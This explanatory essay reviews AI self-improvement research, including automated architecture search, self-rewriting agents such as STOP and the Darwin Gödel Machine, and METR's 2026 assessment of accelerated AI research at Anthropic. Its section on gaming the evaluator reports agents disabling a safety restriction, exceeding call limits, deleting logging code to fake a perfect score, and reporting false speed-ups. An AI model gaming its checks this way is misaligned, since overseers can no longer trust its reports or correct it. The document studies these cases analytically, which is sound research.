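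ASI-Arch worked on linear attention. A standard Transformer compares each word with every earlier word, so its computation grows with the square of the text's length. Linear attention summarises the earlier words in a memory of fixed size, so its computation grows in proportion to the length. ASI-Arch started from DeltaNet, a human design of this kind, and ran 1,773 experiments on models with 20 million parameters. In these, 1,350 candidates beat DeltaNet and passed the other checks. The developers tested about 150 of them at 340 million parameters, counted 105 as state of the art, and trained five at 1.3 billion. The project took about 20,000 GPU-hours.

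The best of the five beat DeltaNet by an average of 0.97 points across 14 tests, while Mamba2, the strongest human design in the comparison, beat it by 0.34. But eight of the tests had also guided the search. The winner beat DeltaNet by 1.52 points on those eight and by only 0.25 on the six new ones. Some of its lead therefore probably came from selection, because a search that uses particular tests tends to keep designs that happen to do well on them.

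Differences this small are also hard to trust. The developers had a language model judge the candidates and told it to give DeltaNet 5 points out of 10 and Gated DeltaNet, a later human design, 10. But in their final tests, Gated DeltaNet scored 0.58 points lower than DeltaNet.

The five designs also trained 18 to 32 per cent more slowly than DeltaNet and used 42 to 99 per cent more memory. Xu and colleagues trained all the models on the same amount of text. Given equal training time instead, DeltaNet could have processed 21 to 48 per cent more text than the others, which might have removed much of the new designs' lead.

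The supposed scaling law was that the number of state-of-the-art designs rose almost in a straight line with the number of experiments. The search screened candidates against DeltaNet throughout, rather than requiring each design to beat the one before, and three-quarters of them passed, so the count could keep rising even if the best design stopped improving. Xu and colleagues also compared ASI-Arch with OpenEvolve, an open-source program that evolves code, and found that 37 per cent of ASI-Arch's attempts produced valid results, against 8 per cent of OpenEvolve's. This shows the value of a pipeline built for the job, but a comparison with random changes to DeltaNet would have been a better test of how much the language models' choices added.

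There is better evidence that some of the discoveries were real. ASI-Arch summarised what its best designs had in common as a set of rules and applied them to three other model families. All three improved, two of them by 0.35 points or less and the third by 2.05.

#### Where the ideas came from

People supplied ASI-Arch with a library of about 150 ideas from 100 papers on linear attention. Xu and colleagues had a language model trace the origin of each component in the new designs. It attributed 52 per cent to the library, 38 per cent to lessons from earlier experiments and 10 per cent to original ideas. Among the 105 best designs, the share from experiments rose to 45 per cent and the original share fell to 7 per cent. Most of the successful designs combined familiar devices such as gates and convolutions.

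These figures suggest that the system was learning from its own trials while relying on human research, though a language model's opinion of where an idea came from is weak evidence. In a later test, GPT-5.5 compiled the library, a job people had done before. After 120 results, the best score was 2.55, compared with 2.52 for the human library. Two runs of the same set-up had differed by more than that, so the two libraries were about equally good. People therefore don't have to compile the library, although the AI-made one still drew on human research. *ASI-Evolve* (2026), which extends the approach to training data and training algorithms, also starts its architecture search with about 150 entries from 100 papers.

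ASI-Arch's safeguards show how human-designed evaluation can limit discovery. The system discarded any design whose training error was more than 10 per cent below DeltaNet's, because the most likely cause was a bug that let the model see the words it had to predict. This was a sensible way to catch false gains, but it would also have discarded a real improvement of that size.

### A team of research agents

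The latest search of this kind tests how the research itself is organised. *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (Liu, An and colleagues, 2026) describes a team of 16 agents running on GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model. Each agent had a profile from a different field, such as streaming algorithms or dynamical systems, and kept private notes but shared its results. The team had 80 turns, each for one proposal, and trained 63 designs. A formula divided the turns between agents whose ideas had recently worked and agents that had been given few turns.

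The agents' best design, Context-First DeltaNet, adds a second memory to an earlier human design. The new memory gives every query the same background information, and the original memory then corrects what is still wrong. One agent had tried updating the two memories in the opposite order, which improved word prediction but made the model worse at retrieving facts from a text. Another agent reversed the order because of that result.

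Liu and colleagues gave each design the same amount of computation, which is fairer than giving each the same amount of text. At 1.3 billion parameters, Context-First DeltaNet beat the earlier design in every category, but its advantage in retrieval had nearly vanished. In the quick test that guided the search, it scored 50 per cent on retrieval, against 29 for the earlier design. The scores were 30 and 26 per cent in the full test at the same model size, and 67.3 and 66.9 in the larger model.

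They also removed one part of the organisation at a time. The scores combine word prediction, common-sense reasoning and retrieval, with the earlier human design at zero:

| Version of the team | Best score |
|---|---|
| Complete | 1.04 |
| Agents take turns in a fixed order | 0.76 |
| No private notes between turns | 0.56 |
| No profiles from different fields | 0.54 |

The search method seems to matter more here than it did in Li and Talwalkar's tests, perhaps because the agents write their own designs and the space contains far more bad designs. But each row comes from one run, so luck could explain some of the differences. People again limited the search by fixing the network's depth, width and several other parts. Their choice of evaluator also mattered. When the score included only word prediction, the agents found a design that was much better on one prediction test and worse on everything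 else.

### Gains that did not return to the improver

The evidence from AutoML up to about 2020 mostly favours the view that human designers were the limit. People designed the search spaces, training methods and tests that needed little compute, and random search then did nearly as well as more sophisticated methods. Since 2025, language models have taken over part of the design work. If human designers were the limit, improvement should then continue without people, but AgentNAS doesn't test this because it builds one search space and stops. Nobody knows whether it would keep improving if it built a new space around each winner, or whether the gains would shrink from round to round.

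The best evidence against blaming the difficulty of the problem comes from the team without profiles, which found its best design on turn 22 of 80 and then made no further progress. The complete team, using the same language model and tests, found a design on turn 68 that scored almost twice as high. Better designs were still within reach, so the early stall came from how the agents searched. This doesn't show that architectures will stay easy to improve, since the search covered one narrow subject and lasted only 80 turns.

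Testing candidate designs was a problem throughout. Researchers ran searches with thousands of times less computation by training for less time, using smaller models and sharing weights between models, but each of these shortcuts could lead them to choose the wrong design or overestimate its benefits.

These systems are weak evidence on whether self-improvement speeds up, because almost none of them used its own discoveries. Zoph and Le's controller designed image classifiers, which cannot design networks. ASI-Arch used OpenAI's models to propose new designs, and none of the designs it found replaced those models. GPT-6 Astra likewise gained nothing from Context-First DeltaNet. In the growth equation, research effort stayed at the level people had paid for, however good the discoveries were. In their survey of self-improvement, Chen and colleagues name two systems, FunSearch and AlphaEvolve,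 whose discoveries do feed back into the infrastructure for developing AI. Both use language models to rewrite programs.

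## Language-model agents that rewrite their own code

Eurisko could not edit its own control code without causing bugs, but today's language models can program, and the scaffold that supplies their prompts, tools, memory and control flow is ordinary code. If a model edits its own scaffold and the new version makes the next edit, then, unlike in ASI-Arch, its discoveries become part of the system that makes the improvements.

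### STOP

*Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues, 2023) starts with a short program called an improver. The improver takes another program and a way to score it, prompts a language model for better versions, and returns the one with the highest score. Because the improver is a program, it can also take its own code as input.

To score an improver, STOP gives it practice problems, lets it improve a solution to each, and averages the results. In each round, the current improver proposes new versions of itself and picks one to be the improver in the next round, while the language model stays the same.

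The main practice problem was to work out a hidden rule about ten-bit strings from examples, some of them wrong. With GPT-4, the original improver's solutions were right about 61 per cent of the time. Average accuracy over five runs rose during the first three rounds of self-improvement, though accuracy in a single run could fall.

Zelikman and colleagues then took an improver from the fourth round and tried it on five new problems:

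| Problem | Original improver (%) | Improved improver (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Distances between strings | 44.3 | 56.7 |
| Assigning facilities to sites | 20.6 | 22.1 |
| Satisfying logical formulas | 21.2 | 75.1 |
| Splitting a network in two | 58.7 | 74.2 |
| The hidden rule, with no wrong examples | 59.3 | 81.7 |

The improver had become better at improving programs in general, which Eurisko never achieved by editing its control code. But as Zelikman and colleagues point out, an improver that does well on such problems is not necessarily better at improving itself. Three rounds are also too few to estimate k.

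With weaker models, the same loop made results worse. GPT-3.5's average score fell, and only 3 of its 25 runs gained 3 per cent or more. Its ideas were mostly reasonable, but its code was often too simple or wrong. Some of its improvers replaced strings at random, with a small chance of changing each line. This did little harm to a short solution but much more to the longer improver. If each line has a 2 per cent chance of damage, a 10-line program has an 82 per cent chance of staying undamaged, and a 60-line program has a 30 per cent chance. AM had a similar problem when its definitions grew. Mixtral, a model with openly available weights, declined more slowly, partly because many of its changes were harmless edits to prompts and documentation.

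Whether the system succeeded or declined depended on the language model, which people had trained. GPT-4 also used search methods that people had invented, such as genetic algorithms and simulated annealing. But it did more than copy published scaffolds, because one of its designs resembled a method that researchers published after its training data ended.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

STOP keeps one improver at a time, so a bad change can spoil every later round. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) instead keeps an archive of all working versions. Each version is a coding agent, a language model that can run commands and edit files. The system takes its name from Schmidhuber's Gödel machine but uses tests in place of proofs.

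1. The archive starts with one agent. It has a model whose weights stay frozen, a tool for running commands, and a tool that can view or overwrite only whole files.
2. The program picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents that score well and have few working offspring.
3. Another model, OpenAI's o1, reads the record of a task that the parent failed and writes a request for one new feature. The parent adds the feature to its own code.
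4. The new agent tries 10 programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it tries 50 more, and the strongest agents go on to 200 in total.
5. Any agent that can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent.

The chance of choosing an agent in step 2 is proportional to:

1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

Here α is the share of tasks that the agent solves and n is the number of its working offspring. An agent that solves 50 per cent and has four offspring gets a weight of 0.10. One that solves 40 per cent and has none gets 0.27, so the program is more likely to build on the weaker agent. This let the search pass through poor versions that led to better ones. The best agent's ancestors include two that scored below their parents.

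After 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved on SWE-bench, a collection of real bug reports from Python projects, had risen from 20 to 50 per cent. In a separate run on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the share rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The agents had added to their own code a tool for changing part of a file and a procedure for making several attempts at a task and choosing the best. The SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000.

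Zhang and colleagues then removed parts of the system. The Polyglot scores here come from the smaller set of tasks used during the search, on which the starting agent solved 14 per cent:

| Version | SWE-bench (%) | Polyglot (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Complete system | 50.0 | 38.0 |
| Always builds on the best agent | 39.7 | 30.0 |
| Original agent makes every edit | 39.0 | 28.0 |
| No archive | 23.0 | 14.0 |

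The third row tests the effect of recursion by keeping the improver that edits the agents fixed while the agents themselves improve. That version still made about three-fifths of the full gain on both benchmarks, then levelled off. Letting the improved agents do the editing added another 10 or 11 points.

An agent that edits its own scaffold can also become better at producing working successors. In the complete system, 51 per cent of new agents could still edit code, compared with 33 per cent when the original agent made every edit. A successor that can still edit code may not perform better than the agent that produced it.

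Unequal spending weakens the comparison. Both versions ran for 80 rounds, but the one with a fixed improver cost about $10,000 and the complete system cost more than twice as much. Three runs of the complete system on Polyglot averaged 40.7 per cent and varied little, so luck is unlikely to explain its lead there. Zhang and colleagues do not report repeated runs on SWE-bench.

People also set the rule for choosing parent agents, the tests, and the step in which o1 decides what to improve, and the agents could not change any of these.

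### Judging an agent by its descendants

An agent that scores well may produce descendants that perform poorly. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, a successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine, therefore evaluates an agent by its clade, the agent and all its descendants. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes this measure as an approximation to the Gödel machine's ideal, since that machine also evaluates a change by everything it leads to.

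Suppose agent A solves 30 of 60 tasks and its three descendants solve 18 each, while agent B solves 24 and its three descendants solve 40 each. A's clade (A and its descendants) has solved 84 of 240 tasks, and B's has solved 144. The program draws a random number for each agent from a distribution centred near its clade's success rate, here 0.35 for A and 0.60 for B, and expands the agent with the highest draw. It will usually pick B, although A itself scores higher. A new agent with few results has a wide distribution, so the program sometimes picks it too.

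Darzi, Balija and He (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget*, ran their own version of this rule with two language models. They compared it with a method that predicts which edits will work before testing them. Besides Polyglot, they used HumanEval+, a set of short Python problems. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved on problems that the searches had not used, averaged over twelve runs:

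| Agent | Claude, HumanEval+ | Claude, Polyglot | GPT-4o, HumanEval+ | GPT-4o, Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 82.3 | 57.4 | 81.2 | 22.0 |
| Best of 96 early edits | 85.1 | 60.6 | 82.8 | 24.2 |
| Huxley-Gödel selection | 86.5 | 64.0 | 85.1 | 25.7 |
| Prediction before testing | 86.6 | 65.2 | 87.0 | 28.4 |

The agents produced by the early edits were at most two changes away from the starting agent, yet the best of them achieved between two-fifths and two-thirds of the gain from Huxley-Gödel selection. Much of the benefit therefore came from trying many changes rather than building long chains of them.

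The predictor used the parent's score and eight numbers summarising the edit. The program wrote eight edits at a time and tested only those the predictor rated most promising. The predictions were only weakly related to the real results, and the program's lead over Huxley-Gödel selection was small enough to be chance in at least one of the four comparisons. If the lead is real, even a rough guess about an edit can replace some expensive testing, as one would expect if the limits of search explain the stall.

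The Mendel Gödel Machine of 2026 has the highest published scores in this family. Darzi and colleagues cite 93.3 per cent for it on Polyglot and 78.3 per cent on 60 SWE-bench tasks, compared with 56.7 per cent for the Huxley-Gödel Machine. The two systems used different language models, so the difference is weak evidence about which search method is better.

### Is the improved agent a better improver?

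The Darwin Gödel Machine depends on its test task and its method of self-improvement both being programming. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) removed this dependence in *Hyperagents* by combining the part that does the task and the part that makes the changes into one program, all of which the system can edit.

Their system did about as well on Polyglot as the Darwin Gödel Machine and also improved at reviewing papers and designing rewards for robots. It gave itself a lasting memory and a way to track its own performance. The researchers then took agents evolved on the paper and robot tasks and had them do a new one, building graders for answers to Olympiad mathematics problems. The graders were good, and nearly all of the benefit came from the part of the agent that makes changes, not the part that does the task.

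This is the clearest evidence that a system can improve its own improver in a way that carries over to other work. The results do not yet establish self-accelerating improvement, as Zhang, Zhao and colleagues acknowledge, because the language models, tasks, tests and, in the main experiments, the rule for choosing parents all stayed fixed.

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a September 2026 experiment that tested for acceleration more directly. In AIDE², built by the company Weco AI, one agent repeatedly rewrites the code of another, which does small AI research tasks on a fixed budget. The program keeps a rewrite only if the new agent scores higher on data it never sees.

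In eight days, AIDE² tried 99 rewrites of the agent and kept seven, raising its score from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's own product, which people had developed over two years, scored 0.749, and the final agent matched or beat it on four outside benchmarks. Part of the improvement came from shorter prompts, which let the agent make more attempts for the same money. The original agent put its whole history into many of its prompts, while the final one used short summaries, making the typical prompt about 50 times shorter on two of the benchmarks.

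During this run, however, Weco's product did all the rewriting. It stayed the same while the agents improved, as the improver did in the Darwin Gödel Machine's comparison run. Srikanth and colleagues therefore added what they call an ignition test. They had the agent from step 47 do the rewriting for 50 steps and compared it with the product doing the same job from the same starting point.

After three runs each, the average scores were 0.780 with the evolved agent as improver and 0.782 with the product. The evolved agent got close to its final score after about 20 steps and the product after about 40, but the runs varied too much for this difference to prove anything. Srikanth and colleagues call the test inconclusive and further runs prohibitively expensive. The test shows that the evolved agent can do the job about as well as a product that took two years to build, but it would have to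 do better for improvement to accelerate.

### Gaming the evaluator

Eurisko's rule H59 took credit for other rules' discoveries. Agents that edit their own code have found similar tricks, even though they usually can't edit their evaluators.

STOP's first scoring program counted correct answers and divided by the number of questions. When an improver returned its answers in an unexpected arrangement, the program calculated an accuracy of over 1,000 per cent. This can happen when a program compares every answer with every question. With 40 questions, that makes 1,600 comparisons, and if half of them match, the calculated accuracy is 2,000 per cent.

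STOP also limited how often its improvers could call the language model. When Zelikman and colleagues did not enforce the limits strictly, the versions that exceeded them scored better and so were kept. In a separate test, GPT-4 switched off a safety restriction in 0.42 per cent of 10,000 edits, usually with a comment about efficiency. A written warning did not lower the rate.

In a side experiment, Zhang and colleagues used the Darwin Gödel Machine to try to stop agents from falsely claiming to have used tools. The evaluator caught false claims by looking for special markers in the agents' logs. One agent earned a perfect score by removing the code that logged these markers, despite an instruction to leave the markers alone. In the main experiment, o1 received the hidden tests when it suggested improvements, so its suggestions could have revealed the answers. Zhang and colleagues inspected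 the logs and edits and found no sign of this.

Agents do not always game their tests more as they improve. Srikanth and colleagues asked AIDE²'s agents to speed up pieces of code, then checked whether the gain held inside a full program. The starting agent produced false gains in 55 per cent of 38 cases and the final one in 32 per cent, although the search had never rewarded honesty on these tasks. Weco's product produced them in 39 per cent, about three more cases than the final agent. Hiding the scores used to select agents may have helped, because raising only the visible score does not improve an agent's chance of selection.

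### FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

A system can also improve itself by making the next language model cheaper to train. FunSearch, which Google DeepMind published in 2023, had a language model rewrite a short function, ran each version to score it, and gave the model the best ones as examples for the next attempt. It found new constructions for an open mathematical problem, but these did not help build language models.

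AlphaEvolve (2025) extended the method to whole programs, including code used to train Gemini, the family of models that AlphaEvolve runs on. Google DeepMind reported that it made one matrix-multiplication routine 23 per cent faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1 per cent. AlphaEvolve can run on later versions of Gemini and so benefit from the faster training, but people decide what to optimise and when to train a new model.

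That 1 per cent gives a rough estimate of k. Suppose each round of work makes training 1 per cent more efficient, and this makes AlphaEvolve's next search 1 per cent more productive. With the same people and computers, the next round would gain 1.01 per cent. Only the extra 0.01 percentage points come from the loop, so k is about 0.01. If a round brought ten such savings, k would be about 0.1, still far too low to keep the process going without people.

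The assumption could be wrong in either direction. A slightly better-trained model might find no more improvements than the old one, or it might find one that the old model could never have found. Speeding up the routine further would save little training time. Making it 23 per cent faster cut its running time by about 19 per cent and total training time by about 1 per cent. The routine must therefore have taken up about 5 per cent of training time, and removing it altogether would save no more than that.

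### When the model's weights change

Zhang and colleagues left retraining out of the Darwin Gödel Machine because of the computation it would take. Retraining is common elsewhere. In their survey, Chen and colleagues count 340 papers on models that train on data or rewards they generate themselves. In a typical loop, the model trains on its own correct solutions, so the method works best where a program can check the answers. A model that rewards its own output learns to exploit flaws in its own judgement.

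Gains have lasted longest in games. Programs that learned chess and Go by playing against themselves kept improving until they were far better than any person. But people designed the learning method, and it stayed the same throughout.

A-Evolve-Training, which chose its own training changes, comes closer to automating research, but its four rounds are too few to show whether k was above or below 1. The fourth gain would be 73 per cent of the first if k were 0.9 and 133 per cent if k were 1.1, and one noisy benchmark result could hide that difference.

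### Do the gains level off?

In their 2026 paper on introspection, Zhang and colleagues conclude that current self-improvement "consistently saturates". Much of their evidence comes from models that criticise and revise their own answers, and these answers stop improving after a few attempts. This is weak evidence about agents that rewrite their scaffolds because, as Chen and colleagues point out, changes to a scaffold accumulate, while a revised answer is lost when the task ends.

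There is less evidence on scaffolds. The Darwin Gödel Machine levelled off when its improver stayed fixed, but Zhang, Hu and colleagues leave open whether the complete system would have kept improving after 80 rounds. AIDE² seems to have slowed, keeping five of its first 47 rewrites but only two of the next 52.

A slowdown of that kind can occur even if improvements get no harder to find. Suppose every rewrite were a random draw from the same range of quality. The tenth agent would have a one in ten chance of being the best so far, and the hundredth one in a hundred. Over 99 rewrites the program would keep about four, most of them early. AIDE² kept seven in its main run, and two and four in two others, an average of 4.3. The number it kept is therefore no evidence that its rewrites built on one another, though it doesn't prove that they didn't.

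Three features of these systems could make their gains shrink, and each calls for a different remedy.

The first limit is the frozen language model. When Zhang and colleagues moved their SWE-bench agents from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the evolved agent rose from 50 to 59.5 per cent, while the starting agent stayed at about 20. The older model had been limiting the evolved scaffold's performance. Scaffolds can also be specific to one model. The agent that evolved on Polyglot with OpenAI's o3-mini scored only about one point higher than the starting agent when either Claude model ran it. A stall caused by a frozen model supports the view that human designers are the limit, because people supply the part that the loop cannot change. It also partly supports the view that testing costs too much, since the loop could change the model if training were cheap.

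Shrinking gains on a nearly saturated benchmark are not evidence for any of the three explanations. Doubling an agent's odds of solving a task raises a score of 50 per cent to 67 per cent, but it would add only about three points to the Mendel Gödel Machine's 93.3 per cent. Testing agents on harder tasks would show whether progress had slowed.

The third possibility, a weak evaluator, supports the explanation based on search and testing. When an agent solves half of 60 tasks, its score has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points either way, so the test cannot reliably detect a three-point improvement. Testing one agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks cost about $350. Narrowing the margin to two points would take about 2,500 attempts and cost nearly $15,000 per agent, two-thirds of the cost of the whole 80-round run. Even accurate tests would not be enough if agents could game them. The Red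 Queen Gödel Machine, another 2026 successor, lets its evaluators evolve along with the agents, which brings back the problem of checking a new evaluator.

None of this rules out the remaining explanation, that good scaffolds become harder to find. To test it, researchers would have to continue a run with a newer model, harder tasks and more accurate tests, and see whether the gains still shrank. If the gains recovered, the set-up caused the earlier slowdown. The Darwin Gödel Machine paper took a step towards this by testing its finished agents with a different model, but it did not continue the search with that model.

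## Does progress compound when AI does the research?

The agents in the previous section could rewrite their scaffolds, but most could not change the language model they ran on. An AI company can change both. It can use one model to write training code, prepare data and run experiments for the next model, then use that model to do the same for its successor. If k were above 1 for the whole company, its models would improve faster and faster even if it hired people and bought computers no faster than before.

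Most of the evidence on this question used to come from the companies themselves. In 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, invited METR to examine its internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because its staff used AI in their research.

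### What METR measured

METR's researchers worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures for training compute and staff numbers, records of how efficient Anthropic's algorithms had become, and internal surveys. They also interviewed about 15 employees. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive. METR relies on donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it access to their models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

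The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI, the research group behind the original index, uses the rule of thumb that a model scoring five points higher can complete tasks about twice as long. A steady rise in the score therefore already represents exponential growth in the length of tasks that models can complete.

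METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. If scores on the index had been rising by 10 points a year, the length of tasks the models could complete would have doubled every six months. At 1.9 times that rate, it would double about every three months.

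Most of the METR staff on the project concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise them. A clear acceleration was unexpected, since progress had depended on growing compute and each gain was getting harder to find. To cause one, something other than compute would have had to grow remarkably fast.

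Anthropic's training compute grew, but METR was confident that it grew no faster than before. METR tentatively estimated that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration by October 2026, with other causes playing a larger part in late 2025. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, explains that a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration but would not explain why it lasted. The acceleration also began around the time Claude became able to write code for hours on its own. That timing fits METR's explanation but cannot establish it, because several things changed at Anthropic in those months.

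Outsiders cannot check the 80 per cent figure. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not already public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, said in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the details were commercially sensitive and could have shown other developers how to go faster. METR acknowledged that the public now has to trust its judgement more than it should on such an important question. METR's staff also disagreed about how to interpret the evidence they had seen.

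### How solid is the doubling?

The benchmark result depends on the method of analysis. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's alternative analyses gave from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate, and 1.4 times when they included other developers' models. METR suggested that Anthropic might have been catching up with its rivals, or that it had tuned its models less closely to the tests. Catching up would weaken the case for compounding, because repeating an advance is usually easier than making it first.

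The philosopher Toby Ord reached the same figure of 1.4 in a different way. One of Anthropic's models, Mythos, came from a much larger training run than its predecessors, and a larger run usually brings a single jump in ability. Allowing for that jump makes the rest of the line less steep. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that METR had not relied mainly on the benchmark scores, which were just the part that Anthropic let it publish. The economist Karthik Tadepalli tried to check the result with public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but ended up convinced.

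Anthropic's own estimates of the speed-up had been rising. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 in September gave a figure of at least 1.5 times. The figure for a later model, Haiku 5.5, was 1.7. These numbers look like an acceleration in progress, but METR's 1.9 is higher than 1.7 because it includes newer models that Anthropic had not released. An average for the whole year also cannot show whether the pace was still rising at the end.

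The index consists mostly of tasks with clear answers, and models may have improved faster on these than on open-ended work. METR listed two other reasons why it might have overestimated the acceleration: the acceleration may have had causes unrelated to AI, and Anthropic had an unusually slow start between 2023 and 2025. But some growth rates had recently risen further, and the index had sometimes understated how much models could do in practice. In mathematics, for example, benchmark scores had not begun rising much faster, even though AI systems were solving famous open problems.

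The exact number matters to Anthropic because its safety policy includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company meets this threshold if progress is, or is about to become, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. The cause must also plausibly be automation, not faster growth in compute or other inputs.

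In August, Anthropic had reported a speed-up of less than two. METR calculated 1.97 from the company's private figures and, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), found it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed an early-warning threshold. The margins of error are too wide to distinguish 1.97 from 2.

On 10 November, Anthropic announced in a stock-market filing that it had met the threshold. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), it based this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. The announcement is therefore a forecast by people with access to the redacted data, not a new measurement. A few days earlier, McCandlish had promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks.

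METR's assessment covers only Anthropic. Mowshowitz's *AI #196* reports that OpenAI has since published how its models' perplexity after pretraining improved over the years, and proposed that other companies do the same. Such a series could show whether progress is accelerating without relying on a changing set of benchmarks, but not how much of any acceleration came from AI.

### Where people are still needed

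Anthropic's employees reported much larger effects than METR did. In informal polls, users of its best internal model estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive on average, double the figure from a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and speeding up individual employees does not speed up the whole company as much. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey. The sample was small, the framing of the questions could affect the answers, and earlier research had shown that people find it hard to judge how much AI helps them.

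Nearly all of this help came from AI assisting people rather than working by itself. METR found some signs that AI would soon make larger contributions by itself, but concluded that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training a model without people. One researcher described finding very promising directions only because people could give Claude ten ideas and easily see which ones worked.

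Anthropic's figures on automation are easy to misread for this reason. By August 2026 the company rated Claude as leading about a quarter of its research work, up from almost none earlier in the year. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. The futurist Ramez Naam points out in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026) that, in the same data, AI collaborated on or led more than 90 per cent of research tasks but completed none fully autonomously.

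Naam reports, from OpenAI's data, that the company's models succeeded without human help 86 per cent of the time on research tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. If failures were independent and nothing corrected them, a project with 20 such steps would succeed without help only about 5 per cent of the time. The task length at which the models succeeded 80 per cent of the time was also about 15 minutes, and it hardly changed over the first seven months of 2026. On METR's coding tasks, by comparison, an early version of Mythos reached three hours at the same success rate.

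Naam concludes that real AI research is at least ten times harder than benchmarks suggest. The gap is large, but the two sets of tasks differ. Also, if researchers inside a company give a better model harder tasks, its success rate may stay the same while it does more useful work. METR's findings also show that a company can speed up a great deal while its models still need frequent help. A model that fails one time in seven can save a researcher a lot of time if the failures are quick to spot.

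Failures are harder to spot in open-ended research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results, so a lack of programming skill does not explain the failures. Another run on one of the papers, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, ended in much the same way. Two papers are a small sample, and people who have already worked on a question may judge other people's answers strictly.

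Anthropic's automated alignment researchers did better. These AI agents looked for ways to correct alignment failures, meaning unwanted behaviour in AI models. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that the agents' methods had beaten human ideas on seven such failures, but it urged caution about the comparison. The agents may have done better because researchers can usually measure unwanted behaviour before and after a correction, whereas there is no simple score for whether a paper's question is good and its answer convincing.

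### A speed-up and a self-sustaining loop

Anthropic's progress could double with no prospect of an explosion. Suppose a laboratory's research effort doubles every year through hiring, and its progress has settled at a steady pace. It then gives its staff an AI tool that doubles the effect of their work but never improves. Progress doubles at first, but the easy discoveries run out faster, and the pace falls back. The table uses the growth equation from the section on diminishing returns, with λ equal to 1 and the old pace set to 1.

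| Years since the tool arrived | Pace if the tool never improves | Uplift needed to keep the pace at 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 times |
| 1 | 1.33 | 4 times |
| 2 | 1.14 | 8 times |
| 3 | 1.07 | 16 times |

If an AI tool doesn't improve, most of its benefit is gone after two years. To keep progress twice as fast, the tool must become twice as helpful every year, on top of the growth in staff. If Anthropic really did progress twice as fast for a whole year, its AI systems probably became more useful to its researchers over that time. We would expect this if each new model improved the next round of research.

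But such a loop can keep progress from slowing without being able to sustain it alone. In the first section's example of Cunningham and colleagues' model, the effects around the loop multiplied to 0.4, so a 1 per cent improvement led to a further 0.4 per cent, then 0.16 per cent, then 0.064 per cent, for a total approaching 1.67 per cent. The loop therefore adds two-thirds to whatever improvement people and new computers contribute. Progress could continue without those contributions only if the effects multiplied to at least 1.

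METR did not calculate this product, but its estimates allow a rough illustration. Once the pace is steady, k is the loop's share of current progress. At 1.9 times the old pace, the extra progress is 0.9. If AI accounts for 80 per cent of that, it supplies 0.72 out of 1.9, and k is 0.38. The same calculation for other speeds gives:

| Pace compared with before | k | How much stronger the loop must be to reach 1 |
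|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 0.18 | 5.4 times |
| 1.4 times | 0.23 | 4.4 times |
| 1.9 times | 0.38 | 2.6 times |
| 3 times | 0.53 | 1.9 times |

Every row is below 1 only because the calculation assumes that the pace has settled. A company with k above 1 would also pass through 1.9 as its pace increased. The table is best read as showing how strong the loop would be if Anthropic's pace stayed where it is now.

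### Two extrapolations

In July 2026, before METR's assessment began, Cunningham and colleagues judged that the feedback was rising but still too weak to sustain an acceleration. In September, Naam estimated that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away. If his measure of strength is proportional to k, this implies a k between 0.1 and 0.2. He expects AI to improve itself with growing autonomy but thinks diminishing returns will prevent a runaway unless there is a major conceptual breakthrough. He acknowledged that forecasters had repeatedly underestimated AI and that he might be doing the same.

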